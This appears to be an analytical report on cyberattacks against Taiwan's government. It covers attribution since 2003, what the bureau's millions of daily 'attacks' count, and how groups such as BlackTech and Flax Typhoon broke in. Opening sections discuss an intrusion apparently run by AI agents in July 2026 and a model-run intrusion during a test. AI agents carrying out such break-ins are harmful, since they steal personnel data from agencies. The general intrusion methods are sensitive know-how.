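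Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SC Media that this was not the first AI-driven attack on a government but "the first one we've heard about". He is wrong that it was the first known case, because the attacks in Mexico and Thailand were already known. His suspicion that other cases remain unknown is very plausible, given how the known ones were discovered. The hackers in Mexico and Thailand left servers exposed, the July archive turned up online, and Anthropic could see the 2025 operation because the hackers were using its service.

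A careful operator who ran a model on private computers might have avoided both kinds of exposure. The victim's systems would still record logins and requests, so a warning reported by TechNadu that such attacks "would leave no trace" goes too far. But those records might look like an ordinary break-in, and then nobody would count the case as an AI attack. The known cases therefore come from careless operators, and the first AI attack may have happened well before the first known one.

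### What would settle the human share

The most useful evidence would be a complete, dated log of every instruction the operator gave in July, because the same list of actions could result from different amounts of human direction. In the invented Harbour Office break-in, if the operator's only instruction was "get the staff records", then the agents found the neglected booking page, the clerk's password and the test server by themselves. If the log also contained "try the booking page" and "now look in the shared folder", then a person solved much of the problem and the agents carried out the steps.

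For this reason, a record of actions isn't enough, however detailed. Cardiet describes a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators recovered roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. OpenAI confirmed that its models had carried out the intrusion during a test, so it could say how the test was set up and that no human directed the individual steps. Dream has no equivalent statement from the operator of the Taiwan intrusion.

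Even a log of instructions could be misleading if it covered only one channel. In the Unit 42 case, the operator controlled the agent through Telegram, so the absence of further Telegram messages suggests that the operator left it alone, but someone with access to the machine could also have typed commands directly. A convincing record of the July intrusion would need to cover every way of giving the system commands and show what started each of the 12 waves.

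Investigators could fill part of the gap by comparing each login and request in the Taiwanese government's logs with the actions in Dream's archive. Activity that matched would probably be the agents' work. Unmatched activity might be the "manual operations" that MODA described, but it could also be the work of an unrelated intruder, or of the agents if the archive is missing files. Outsiders can't make this comparison without both the archive and the logs.

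## How has the cyber campaign against Taiwan's government developed since the early 2000s?

### First accusations, 2003 to 2007

On 3 September 2003, Taiwan's Cabinet accused China of waging systematic information warfare against the island. Its spokesman, Lin Chia-lung, who later became foreign minister, said hackers in the Chinese provinces of Hubei and Fujian had broken into at least 30 government agencies and 50 private companies. The agencies included the defence ministry, the police, the central bank and the commission that runs elections. According to the Taipei Times, the hackers first planted 23 different Trojan horses (programs that look harmless but let an outsider in) on the networks of ten Taiwanese technology companies, then used those networks to reach their other targets.

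Lin attributed the finding to "national intelligence". Tsai Ching-yen, the minister who briefed the Cabinet, said that no government information appeared to be missing, so the hackers probably wanted to paralyse the country's computers. He said they might also have been attempting theft or preparing for a future war.

Tsai's reasoning was shaky, because an agency that has just found an intruder often can't tell what the intruder copied, and Tsai complained that some agencies had reported late or tried to fix the problem alone. But the suspicion that China was preparing to disable Taiwan's systems isn't new.

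The next accusation came in June 2004, when an unnamed Cabinet official said Chinese hackers had broken into databases of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which was then in government, according to InformationWeek's *Taiwan Accuses China Of Launching Cyberattack*. They reportedly stole classified details of senior party figures' visits to the United States. A press report reposted on the Information Security News mailing list adds that the official thought the party's headquarters was an easier target than the Presidential Office or the defence ministry.

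Beijing usually denies hacking, but in 2007 it accused Taiwan of stealing secrets. According to the Taipei Times (2007), Yang Yi, a spokesman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, said Taiwanese intelligence agencies had for years stolen network secrets from the mainland "on a broad scale". That may well be true, since Taiwan has obvious reasons to spy on China, but it wouldn't disprove the charges against Beijing.

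### The contractors, 2018 to 2020

Taipei says the pressure increased after voters elected Tsai Ing-wen president in 2016, according to AFP's *Thousands of Taiwan government email accounts 'hacked by China'* (2020). Tsai refused to accept Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of "one China".

The justice ministry's Investigation Bureau gave the best official account of this period on 19 August 2020. Liu Chia-zung, a deputy director in its cybersecurity office, said Chinese groups had attacked at least ten government agencies, about 6,000 officials' email accounts, and at least four technology companies that provided services to the government since 2018.

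Press reports disagree about what the 6,000 refers to. AFP says the hackers gained access to about 6,000 accounts. The Taipei Times first says they attacked that many accounts, and then that about 6,000 emails leaked in one case. A single account can hold thousands of emails, so a breach of 6,000 accounts could be far larger than a leak of 6,000 emails. The hackers covered their tracks, so investigators couldn't identify what else they had taken.

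Liu named four groups: BlackTech, Taidoor, Mustang Panda and APT40. He said the government believed the Chinese Communist Party backed two of them, BlackTech and Taidoor. There was already some outside evidence that Taidoor concentrated on Taiwan. Trend Micro's *Taidoor Campaign Targets Government Agencies in Taiwan* identified victims of malware with the same name by matching its network traffic. Every victim it found was in Taiwan, and most were government organisations.

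The contractors were probably the most important part of Liu's account. Agencies often let these companies log in remotely to maintain important systems, according to a bureau summary that New Taipei's Bali district circulated to warn its staff. One weak supplier could therefore expose several agencies, much as the ten technology companies had in 2003. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Accuses Chinese Hackers of Targeting Its Citizens’ Data* reported that the hackers wanted citizens' personal data as well as government documents.

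The Taiwan Affairs Office didn't respond to the Taipei Times. Beijing maintained that it was not involved in hacking and that it punished hackers.

### The Pelosi visit, August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taipei on 2 August 2022, and the attacks around her visit were much easier for the public to see. The Record reported that a denial-of-service attack raised traffic to the Presidential Office's website to 200 times its normal level and took the site offline for about 20 minutes. Attackers also hit the websites of the foreign and defence ministries and the main airport. The Taipei Times reported that screens in some 7-Eleven shops called Pelosi a "warmonger" and that China's flag appeared on the website of Kaohsiung's environmental bureau.

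Audrey Tang, who became Taiwan's first digital affairs minister later that month, said the volume of attacks on government sites was 23 times the previous daily record. But Tang later told visiting foreign politicians that the attackers had not infiltrated the government or leaked confidential documents, according to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Tang compared the attack to keeping a phone line busy. It seems to have done less lasting harm than the quiet break-ins of 2018 to 2020.

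It is unclear who was responsible. Officials said the traffic came from addresses in China, Russia and elsewhere, but did not directly blame the Chinese government (Wu and Baptista, 2022, *From 7-11s to train stations, cyber attacks plague Taiwan over Pelosi*). Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, a cybersecurity college, thought Chinese activists were probably responsible. He told The Jerusalem Post (2022) that a similar set of Chinese addresses had been scanning for easy targets since the previous Friday, in a way that didn't match the usual behaviour of government hackers.

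A group calling itself APT 27 claimed responsibility on YouTube. Western authorities have accused APT 27 of working for the Chinese state, but the claim is weak evidence of Chinese state involvement. APT 27 is a label that outside analysts use, anyone can put it on a video, and a real espionage group gains little from publicity. China's foreign ministry declined to comment.

Tang believed there was coordination, and said the drills after Pelosi's visit were the first time cyberattacks and disinformation had been so closely combined. Ullrich could still be right about the traffic, since activists may have flooded the websites while others, possibly working for the state, spread false stories about what had happened.

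Eryk Waligora, a specialist at the consulting firm Accenture, told Wu and Baptista that the website attacks were "more theatre than threat". He said a campaign between November 2021 and February 2022, which forced several Taiwanese financial institutions to suspend online transactions, was more sophisticated and more damaging. Chang points out in *Psyops and Cyberwar in Taiwan*, though, that a government can't communicate with citizens through its websites while they are down. The attacks came in August 2022, when China was firing missiles into the sea around the island.

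### From the 2024 election to June 2026

Spying continued around the January 2024 presidential election. Trend Micro reported that a Chinese group it calls Earth Lusca had emailed infected documents about China-Taiwan relations to people in government, universities and politics (Hsu and Pan, *Chinese hackers target Taiwan before elections, firm says*).

In June 2024 another security company, Recorded Future, said a group it calls RedJuliett had tried to break into more than 70 Taiwanese organisations, including three universities and a facial recognition company with government contracts. Recorded Future saw the group looking for weaknesses but couldn't say whether it got in, according to ABC News' *Chinese hackers have stepped up attacks on Taiwanese organizations, cybersecurity firm says*. Recorded Future placed the group in Fuzhou, in Fujian, one of the two provinces the Cabinet had named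 in 2003. This is weak evidence of continuity, because Fujian faces Taiwan across the strait and is a natural base for anyone spying on it.

The NSB then described a wider range of targets. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that government agencies still made up 80% of the 906 cases the bureau recorded in 2024, but attacks on communications rose by 650%, on transport by 70% and on defence suppliers by 57%. The bureau also accused China's cyber forces of working with civilian hackers to extort money from manufacturers. It said they sold Taiwanese citizens' data and then used social media to criticise the island's poor security. Interaksyon's *Chinese cyberattacks on Taiwan government averaged 2.4 million a day in 2024* says the Taiwan Affairs Office didn't respond to Reuters.

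In its report on 2025, the bureau said attacks on the energy sector had risen tenfold and attacks on emergency services and hospitals by 54%. This time Beijing responded through Peng Qing'en, a spokesperson for the Taiwan Affairs Office, who on 21 January 2026 accused the DPP, which was again in government, of inventing the charges to distract from its failures. Peng said Chinese authorities had dealt with nearly 4,000 cyberattacks from Taiwan in 2025, a rise of 25%, according to a translation in Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*. Peng didn't address any of the hospitals, energy companies or hacking groups in the bureau's report.

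The last case before July 2026 was again espionage by email. On 29 May the Indian security company Seqrite published *Operation Dragon Weave* (Patel, 2026), which describes phishing aimed at officials and citizens in Taiwan and the Czech Republic. The targets also included researchers, technology companies and banks, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Taiwanese targets received a file whose name presented it as the result of a project application. The Czech version imitated a social security appointment and included specific people's names, according to Central News Agency's *Suspected Chinese Hackers Target Taiwan and Czech Republic in Phishing Campaign* (2026). Opening the files could give the hackers remote control of the computer.

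Seqrite attributed the operation to a suspected China-linked group. The Central News Agency noted that Seqrite's report appeared just before the president of the Czech Senate, Miloš Vystrčil, visited Taiwan, but the publication date is very little evidence of why the hackers acted when they did.

### Footholds in energy, telecoms and hospitals

An intruder who wants to disable a power company on the first day of a war needs to prepare well in advance, because finding a way in takes time and the company might disconnect its systems once fighting starts. This is the main reason to worry about intruders who get into infrastructure but seem to steal little. Wu and Baptista cite several think-tank reports according to which China would very likely begin an assault on Taiwan with a cyberattack on targets such as the power grid. The NSB likewise interprets the 2025 figures as evidence of a deliberate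 attempt "to disrupt or paralyze Taiwanese government and social functions".

The evidence for this is strongest in energy. The bureau says hackers intensively probed energy companies' industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery, and planted malware. Fang (2026), in *China Hit Taiwan With 2.63 Million Cyberattacks Daily in 2025, Report Says*, adds that they sometimes planted it during software upgrades. Fang also reports the bureau's view that Beijing wanted to learn how the companies operate, buy supplies and run their backup systems. That information would be particularly useful for planning a blackout or a blockade, though a spy might want it without any plan to attack.

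Intrusions into telecoms are harder to interpret. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China intensifies Cyber-Attacks on Taiwan as Energy Sector Sees Tenfold Spike*, the bureau said hackers went through service providers and subcontractors to reach sensitive and backup communication links. That access lets an intruder listen in peacetime and might also let them cut the links in a war, so investigators can't determine the intruder's purpose from the access alone.

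The hospital cases mostly look like crime. Attackers used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold stolen medical data on hidden online markets. Ransomware is a poor choice for anyone who wants to keep access to a hospital's network, because the hospital notices the attack immediately and then searches the network. The bureau counted at least 20 cases in 2025, though Focus Taiwan interprets these as ransomware attacks and Fang interprets them as sales of data.

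Two of the bureau's figures are also evidence against a plan to disable everything at once. Attacks on water fell by 50% in 2025 and attacks on finance by 48.2%, though both sectors would be obvious targets in a war. Focus Taiwan's *China launched 2.63 million daily cyberattacks against Taiwan in 2025* (2026) points out that the bureau counts attempts and didn't say how many succeeded. A tenfold rise in attempts might therefore have produced many new footholds or none.

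The evidence supports wider targeting, so "shift" is slightly too strong a word. Document theft never stopped, and the bureau says phishing against central government agencies continued through 2025. The bureau has published this kind of data only since 2023, so the greater attention to infrastructure may partly reflect what it chose to report. Preparation for conflict is a plausible motive for the targeting of energy, and perhaps of telecoms.

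Burnham (2026), an analyst at the American research institute Foundation for Defense of Democracies, recommends that Taiwan invest more in resilience and recovery. This advice is sound even if the motive is only espionage, because a company that can rebuild its systems quickly is better off either way.

### Do attacks follow the patrols?

The NSB bases its claim about timing mainly on the fact that cyberattacks escalated during 23 of 40 patrols in 2025. The bureau describes this overlap in fairly modest terms, as "a certain extent of correlation" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *China-linked groups intensify attacks on Taiwan's critical infrastructure, NSB warns*).

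Whether 23 escalations in 40 patrols suggest a link depends on what "escalated" means, and the published accounts don't define it. If it means only that there were more attacks than on the day before, that would be true of about half of all days, so chance alone would produce about 20 escalations in 40 patrols, and 23 or more about one time in five. If it means that the day was among the busiest fifth of the year, chance would produce only about eight, and 23 would be very strong evidence of a link.

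The number of days the bureau allowed around each patrol also matters. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense says patrols take place three or four times a month. If the bureau counted any rise within three days before or after a patrol, the 40 patrols could cover up to 280 days of the year, and most peaks would fall near a patrol by chance.

The claim about political events has the same problem. The bureau says attacks peaked in May 2025, around the first anniversary of President Lai Ching-te's inauguration. BusinessWorld's *Chinese cyberattacks on Taiwan infrastructure averaged 2.6 million a day in 2025* adds that hacking also rose in November, when Vice President Hsiao Bi-khim spoke at the European Parliament. But the bureau's list of sensitive moments includes major ceremonies, important government statements and overseas visits by senior officials, so almost any peak would fall near one.

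MODA's monthly counts of threat intelligence allow a rough check, though they aren't limited to attacks from China. The May, July and November figures below are derived from the changes reported in the following month's bulletin, and the September figure comes from that month's own bulletin.

| Month in 2025 | Pieces of intelligence | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May | 92,632 | Anniversary of Lai's inauguration |
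| June | 89,675 | |
| July | 92,214 | |
| August | 89,438 | |
| September | 65,230 | |
| November | 62,795 | Hsiao's speech in Europe |
| December | 61,580 | Drills from the 29th |

MODA's figures give very little support to the bureau's account. May was high, but July's total was within half a percent of May's, and November was one of the lowest months shown. The figures don't refute the account, because the bureau was counting attacks on infrastructure as well as government, and a rise lasting a few days could disappear in a monthly total.

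The drills at the end of December are a more direct test, but the bureau's own figures cast doubt on the increase it reported. It told legislators that attacks on government networks increased to about 2.08 million on the first day and 2.09 million on the second, the Taipei Times reported. Yet the bureau had earlier put the average for the government's service network at more than 2.8 million a day, according to Focus Taiwan's *Government network hit by over 2.8 million cyberattacks a day* (2025). If both figures cover the same network, attacks on the drill days were about a quarter below average. Attacks may have dropped late in the year and then risen when the drills began, but the bureau would need to publish the figures for the days just before the drills to show this.

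The case for coordination with military drills is stronger for denial-of-service attacks. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese cyberattacks on Taiwan government averaged 2.4mil a day* (2025), the bureau says China launched them against transport and financial websites during drills in 2024, when Beijing held two large exercises, in May and October. An attacker who wants to frighten the public has good reason to take down a bank's website while warships are offshore. A spy copying files gains little from that timing and may prefer a week when Taiwan's defenders are less alert.

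Even a real correlation wouldn't prove that anyone gave an order. A speech by Lai could lead the Chinese military to send a patrol and also provoke activists to attack a ministry's website, without either group knowing about the other. Ullrich said in 2022 that many activist attacks respond to what the Chinese press has written. Daily figures that separate floods of traffic from attempts to break in would help distinguish these explanations, and the NSB presumably has them.

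### Is it one campaign?

The NSB thinks a common organisation is behind most of this activity. It says China has "fully integrated" its military, intelligence, industrial and technological capabilities for hacking, according to the Taipei Times. Some continuity in the groups and their targets supports this view. BlackTech and Mustang Panda appear both in the Investigation Bureau's 2020 list and among the five main groups the NSB named for 2025, alongside Flax Typhoon, APT41 and UNC3886. Government agencies and their suppliers have also remained targets since 2003, as we'd expect if Chinese intelligence services kept asking for the same things.

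But the groups do different work, and some of it has little to do with Taiwan's government. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged five alleged members of APT41 with stealing from more than 100 companies and organisations around the world, Fang notes, so Taiwan is only one of the group's targets. Selling hospital records could be a state operation, a private sideline or ordinary crime. The activists whom Ullrich described in 2022 may have acted without orders.

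The group names also make attribution look more certain than it is. Each security company has its own way of grouping intrusions with similar tools, internet addresses and targets. BlackTech is also known as Circuit Panda, Canary Typhoon and Earth Hundu, and none of these names identifies an office or a commander.

The long effort to spy on Taiwan's government, especially through its contractors, can reasonably be called a "campaign", since officials have named groups involved and tied some of them to the Chinese Communist Party. The word fits the whole history since 2003 much less well, because that history includes website floods, ransomware and break-ins that nobody has firmly attributed. Spies, criminals and activists all attack the same Taiwanese ministries, so the target alone doesn't show that an attack was part of a Chinese state campaign.

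## What do the reported millions of attacks a day count?

The National Security Bureau (NSB) counted 960,620,609 attempts to break into Taiwan's critical infrastructure in 2025, an average of 2.63 million a day. Infosecurity Magazine reported the yearly total but wrongly described the daily average as the number of attempts on a single organisation.

The bureau said the count was up 6% from 2024 and 113% from 2023, according to BusinessWorld. Those percentages imply about 1.24 million attacks a day in 2023 and 2.48 million in 2024, so nearly all of the increase came between those two years.

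| Period | Attacks a day | What the bureau said it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.4 million | Government Service Network |
| 2025, to autumn | 2.8 million | Government Service Network |
| 2025, whole year | 2.63 million | Critical infrastructure |
| 2026, January to September | 2.58 million | Government Service Network |

### Government network or critical infrastructure?

The Government Service Network links agencies to one another and carries public services such as tax payment. Critical infrastructure covers nine sectors, including energy, water, hospitals and finance. The 2.4 million published for 2024 and the 2.63 million published for 2025 are labelled differently, and comparing them gives a rise of nearly 10% instead of 6%.

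The bureau seems to have avoided that mistake. Fang gives an earlier average of 2.46 million from the same report. That figure fits 2024 and is close to the base that a 6% rise requires.

The labels are still puzzling because the 2025 total for all nine sectors was smaller than the total for the government's own network, even though government agencies are one of the nine. Lee, reporting for Reuters in October 2025, calculated an average of 2.8 million attacks a day on the government network so far that year, a rise of 17%.

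A fall in attacks late in the year could explain this. If the figure of 2.8 million a day covers the first nine months, those months account for about 764 million attacks. That leaves 196 million of the yearly total for the last 92 days, or 2.1 million a day, which matches the bureau's figures for the start of the December drills. The match suggests that "government network" and "critical infrastructure" may be two names for largely the same data.

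The main evidence against this is that the bureau also published changes by sector, such as the tenfold rise in attacks on the energy sector, which it couldn't have calculated from government traffic alone. The bureau may have combined several sources, or used a narrower definition of an attack for the nine sectors. Until it explains how it counted, the safest comparisons are between figures with the same label.

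On that basis, attacks fell about 8% in 2026, from 2.8 million a day a year earlier to 2.58 million. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Says China-Linked False or Disputed Information Rose About 48%* (2026) gives the new figure as the bureau's average for January to September, and the Taiwan edition of the Epoch Times specifies that it refers to the Government Service Network. The broadcaster SET News (三立新聞網) nevertheless presented it as an escalation in *中共升高「網路駭侵」每天平均258萬次！國安局：不排除介入九合一大選* (2026), whose headline says that China had stepped up its hacking.

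Officials have added to the confusion. On 4 November 2026, two weeks after the bureau released its new figure, the digital affairs minister, Lin Yi-jing, told a conference that government networks faced about 2.8 million intrusion attempts a day (謝, 2026, *數發部：台灣政府網路每日平均遭受約280萬次入侵嘗試*). He was probably repeating the 2025 number. Lin also warned that AI was making attacks more automated and larger in scale. That may be right, but the bureau's count was lower in 2026, the year of the July intrusion, than in 2025.

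### What a sensor counts as an attack

Lin gave the clearest official explanation, though it is available only at second hand. He said in September 2026 that the daily total might include scans, probes and attempts that defences blocked before they did any damage, and that it didn't mean 2.6 million successful break-ins, according to 何 (2026), *台灣日均260萬次網路攻擊 數位部長點名境外勢力*, which relied on the trade publication Insurance Business.

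Even that doesn't settle what counts as one attack. Suppose a program tests 50 possible entry points on each of 20 computers in the invented Harbour Office. The office's firewall, which filters traffic from outside, blocks every attempt and writes 1,000 lines in its log. An analyst would call this one scan, while an automatic counter might record 1,000 attacks. The difference can be even larger for floods of traffic, because one denial-of-service attack can consist of millions of requests. The bureau lists such floods among China's four main tactics, and published accounts of its report don't explain how it counts them.

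The bureau's claim about software flaws doesn't establish how serious the attempts are, partly because two outlets report it differently. Focus Taiwan reports that attempts to exploit flaws in hardware and software made up more than half of the total, which would be at least 1.3 million a day. Infosecurity Magazine says they featured in more than half of China's hacking *operations*, and one operation can generate anywhere from one attempt to a million. Even if Focus Taiwan's version is right, many of these attempts may have been automatic, since a program can try the same well-known flaw on every address it finds without anyone choosing the target.

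Some of this traffic reaches every country. MODA's report on 2025 cites the security company Fortinet, which recorded more than 30,000 scans a second worldwide in 2024, or at least 2.6 billion a day. Taiwan's 2.63 million attacks a day are about a thousandth of that number.

The two counts use different methods, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of scale. Fortinet's count rose 16.7% in 2024, while Taiwan's roughly doubled, so growth in background scanning alone probably doesn't explain Taiwan's increase.

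### How the attacks become Chinese

The NSB said in its report on 2024 that China was behind most of the attacks on the government network but did not give China's share, according to Focus Taiwan's *Daily cyberattacks on Taiwan government double in 2024* (2025). A year later the bureau attributed all 2.63 million attacks a day to "China's cyber army". Lin named China, North Korea, Iran and Russia as the main sources. On 26 November 2026, two days before local elections, Liang Wen-chieh of the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China, blamed the Chinese Communist Party for all 2.58 million a day (謝, 2026, *梁文傑：中共對台網路侵擾每天258萬次 盼投開票日順利*).

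Internet addresses can't establish where the attacks come from. In *114年度國家資通安全情勢報告* (2026), its report on 2025, MODA traced about 60% of the addresses behind detected threats to other countries. Of those, 52% were in the United States, 11% in the Netherlands and 6% in Japan. MODA calls these foreign addresses stepping stones, because attackers route their traffic through rented or hijacked machines to hide where it starts.

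Investigators can sometimes trace an attack past a stepping stone by examining the machine itself or recognising the intruder's tools. Paganini notes that the bureau works with other countries on such investigations. But nobody could do that for 2.6 million events a day. The bureau presumably either matches traffic automatically against addresses and tools it already links to China, or attributes the whole count to China because it believes China is responsible for most of it. The first method would miss traffic from new Chinese infrastructure and include some traffic from others, and the second would overstate China's share.

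### From attempts to incidents

The daily count only loosely tracks the number of serious incidents. According to the bureau, Taiwan's intelligence agencies recorded 906 cases in 2024, up about 20% from 752 in 2023, while the daily count doubled. Beijing's claim to have dealt with nearly 4,000 attacks from Taiwan in 2025 looks more like a count of cases than of attempts, so it can't be meaningfully compared with the bureau's 960 million.

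By MODA's figures, the government network was receiving about 2.8 million attacks a day in September 2025, or 84 million in the month if that average held. MODA's bulletin for the month lists only 65,230 pieces of threat intelligence and 106 reported incidents. It classed 19% of the identifiable threats, or up to 12,000 pieces, as intrusion, mostly unauthorised access. Even that figure is not a count of break-ins, because several pieces may describe the same compromised machine and some may be false alarms.

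Some of that month's incidents were probably never counted among the 84 million attacks, because a firewall doesn't detect an infected USB stick when somebody plugs it in. The National Institute of Cyber Security found government devices making connections typical of malware called PUBLOAD, and the agencies traced most of these infections to USB sticks.

The yearly reports, including MODA's *113年度國家資通安全情勢報告* (2025), which covers 2024, also give figures for email and for the severity of incidents. Severity runs from level 1 to level 4, depending on the damage to a system's confidentiality, accuracy and availability.

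| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails checked | 229.1 million | 109.6 million |
| Suspicious emails | 6.03 million (2.63%) | 1.49 million (1.36%) |
| Phishing emails | 2.36 million | 0.93 million |
| Spam carrying malware | 0.38 million | 0.84 million |
| Level 1 incidents | 83.97% | 85.48% |
| Level 2 incidents | 13.91% | 9.86% |
| Level 3 incidents | 2.12% | 4.66% |
| Level 4 incidents | None | None |

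Suspicious emails fell by three quarters in 2025, even though the NSB reported more attacks that year. MODA checked only half as many emails and doesn't explain why, but the share that was suspicious also fell by about half. Spam carrying malware more than doubled over the same period. Whether attacks on the government rose or fell in 2025 therefore depends on the type of attack.

The share of incidents rated level 3 more than doubled, but MODA published only shares for the year, not the number of incidents. September's 106 incidents were about half as many as in September 2024. If the whole year followed that pattern, the number of level 3 incidents would have risen by only about a tenth.

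The incident figures for the two years may also count different things. The 2024 report says its analysis of incident reports leaves out the government's own attack exercises. The 2025 report doesn't mention leaving them out, and it describes successful attacks by exercise teams as one cause of incidents. This difference could help explain why website attacks rose from 4.9% to 12.85% of incidents.

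These totals also depend on what is detected. In 2025, 72.89% of incident reports came from agencies that had first received a warning from someone else, up from 48.08% in 2024. The increase may reflect better central monitoring or the inclusion of exercises.

### The July intrusion inside the total

The four days of the July intrusion would contain about 10.5 million counted attacks at 2.63 million a day, or 10.3 million at the 2026 average for the government network.

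Nobody has published the number of requests the agents sent. If each of the 12 attack waves included 10,000 requests and the sensors counted every request as an attack, the operation would have added 120,000 attacks, or 1.2% of the four-day total and less than 0.02% of the total for January to September. If the sensors grouped each wave into one event, the operation would have added 12 attacks.

The most damaging steps of the intrusion might have added nothing to the daily count. The agents entered internal systems with valid logins and copied the personnel records, and a system set up to count refused connections would not count either step.

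By contrast, 10,000 hijacked home cameras that each probed the government network 100 times a day would add a million attacks, raising the daily count by more than a third, even if none of them got into anything. The count is a reasonable measure of how much hostile traffic the defences handle, and of changes in that traffic if the bureau keeps its sensors and rules the same. It is a poor guide to the attackers' skill or success, and it does not show whether a request came from an AI agent, a person or a simple script.

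The July intrusion is more likely to appear in MODA's severity figures for 2026, but a theft from several agencies might count as only a few incidents. Readers would therefore need the number of incidents at each severity level, which MODA left out of its last two yearly reports.

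## How did human-operated intrusions into Taiwan's government work?

Security companies and Taiwanese investigators have published detailed accounts of how attackers carried out several intrusions before July 2026, which the daily counts can't show. In these cases people chose the main steps, usually with a lot of help from ordinary software.

### The five groups the NSB named

The NSB named BlackTech, Flax Typhoon, Mustang Panda, APT41 and UNC3886 as the main attackers of Taiwan's critical infrastructure in 2025.

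BlackTech writes much of its own malware and often gets into large organisations through smaller ones they trust. American and Japanese agencies linked the group to China in CISA's 2023 advisory *People's Republic of China-Linked Cyber Actors Hide in Router Firmware*, which dates the group's activity to 2010. *BlackTech* (2020), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of hacking methods, lists Taiwan, Japan and Hong Kong as the group's main targets in East Asia. The security company Symantec, which calls the group Palmerworm, declined to link it to any country in its 2020 study *Palmerworm*, but noted that Taiwanese officials believed China backed it.

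Flax Typhoon is known for staying in networks for a long time while using very little malware. Microsoft describes it as a state group based in China, and the US government has designated it state-sponsored, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Mustang Panda mostly spies on governments and diplomats. *CYBER THREAT LANDSCAPE REPORT*, by the security company CYFIRMA, also lists energy infrastructure among the group's targets and says analysts commonly associate the group with China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service.

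APT41 steals trade secrets and technology, and the US Justice Department charged alleged members of the group in 2020. UNC3886 is the label that Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, uses for a China-linked group that specialises in breaking into network equipment. The best-known accounts of its work concern countries other than Taiwan, including Singapore, whose government publicly named the group in 2025.

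### BlackTech and the suppliers

Hackers reached Taiwanese agencies through contractors' remote logins. The best account of this is the Investigation Bureau's 2020 case against BlackTech and Taidoor. According to the bureau's summary for government employees, most of these contractors spent little on security and had no security staff.

BlackTech first took over routers in Taiwan whose owners had never updated them or changed the factory settings, and used them as relays for its malware. This probably made the traffic look less suspicious, since an infected office computer would be contacting an ordinary local address.

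The hackers then attacked the suppliers, or sometimes the agencies themselves, by exploiting public websites, sending phishing emails and cracking employees' passwords for the VPN, an encrypted connection that lets a distant computer work as if it were inside the office network. Once inside, they moved between machines and installed a program called Waterbear, which communicated with the relay stations and sent out stolen data in encrypted form. They also installed legitimate VPN software on victims' servers so that they would still have a way in if somebody removed the malware.

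The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Taiwanese government agencies and officials' email accounts* (2020) attributes the attacks on at least four suppliers to the Taidoor malware instead. Both accounts may be right, because the bureau said both groups had often infiltrated agencies and their contractors, according to Taiwan News. The bureau also published 11 web domains for agencies and businesses to block.

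It is less clear what the hackers got. The South China Morning Post quotes the bureau as saying that the groups "hacked into" the agencies, which suggests that the attacks succeeded. But the bureau could identify no loss beyond the leaked emails, and it did not say how long the hackers had stayed in any agency.

The best substitute is evidence from intrusions into private companies. Symantec found that BlackTech was active on a Taiwanese media company's network from August 2019 to August 2020. The group stayed several months at a Taiwanese finance company, about two weeks at an electronics company and only a couple of days at a Japanese engineering firm. Symantec couldn't see what the group took from any of them. The range suggests that the hackers left quickly when a network was of little use, although they may have lost access instead.

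The same approach works on a company's branch offices. CISA and its partners describe BlackTech breaking into foreign subsidiaries of Japanese and American companies, then using the trust between office routers to reach headquarters. On some routers, the group replaced the built-in software with its own version so that it could log in without leaving a record. This is specialised work, because the altered software has to get past the router's own checks.

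Supplier attacks made up 4% of the attacks the NSB counted in 2025, according to Fang. Attacks that exploited software and hardware flaws made up 57%, denial-of-service attacks 21% and attacks that deceived people 18%. The 4% share is a poor measure of the damage from supplier attacks because one supplier can expose many agencies.

Hackers also kept using the method after the bureau's warning. In a 2025 briefing, 張, a manager at the National Institute of Cyber Security, described hackers who entered through a flaw on a supplier's machine and searched the supplier's network for a computer that the customer agency trusted. From that computer, they broke into the agency's database server and sent data out through a web address that imitated ChatGPT's name.

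### Flax Typhoon's unused access

Microsoft's *Flax Typhoon using legitimate software to quietly access Taiwanese organizations* (2023) describes a campaign against dozens of organisations, nearly all in Taiwan, including government agencies, schools or universities, manufacturers and IT companies. Flax Typhoon, the group behind the campaign, had been active since mid-2021.

The group got in through known flaws in servers that anyone on the internet could reach. On each server it left a web shell, a hidden program that lets an intruder run commands remotely. After that it mostly used Windows' built-in tools and a legitimate VPN program, which it renamed to look like part of the operating system. The VPN's traffic closely resembled ordinary secure web browsing. Antivirus software had little to detect because nearly everything the group ran was something an administrator might also run.

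Microsoft calls this "hands-on-keyboard activity", meaning that a person typed commands and read the results. The operators collected passwords and used the machines they controlled to scan for others. They did very little after that, and Microsoft, which saw no theft of data, called the pattern unusual.

Flax Typhoon may have been saving the access for a crisis. It may also have had more footholds than people to exploit them. Or it may have stolen data where Microsoft couldn't see it. This is quite possible, since Microsoft said it lacked visibility into other parts of the group's activity. The NSB's theory of preparation for conflict fits the first explanation, but the campaign gives little reason to prefer that explanation to the others.

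Recorded Future studied what is very probably the same group, which it calls RedJuliett, in *Chinese State-Sponsored RedJuliett Intensifies Taiwanese Cyber Espionage via Network Perimeter Exploitation* (2024). The report covers November 2023 to April 2024, when the group scanned or tried to break into at least 75 organisations, all but four of them in Taiwan. The targets included eight universities, two aerospace companies with military contracts and two think tanks that study Taiwan's economic policy.

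Recorded Future also identified 24 likely victims, about 60% of them in Taiwan, which would be 14 or 15 organisations. They included Taiwanese government bodies, and the three universities and the facial recognition company mentioned in press reports. For most of the organisations it saw RedJuliett probing, Recorded Future couldn't say whether the group got in, but press reports incorrectly applied this to all of them.

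The evidence for the 24 victims is good but indirect. Their networks were in regular contact with a VPN server that the group controlled, which suggests that the group's software was running inside them. Recorded Future didn't establish what the hackers took or how long they had been there, and it warned that they may have broken into the universities only to reach other targets. Dividing 24 by 75 wouldn't give a success rate, because Recorded Future found the victims and the probed organisations in different ways.

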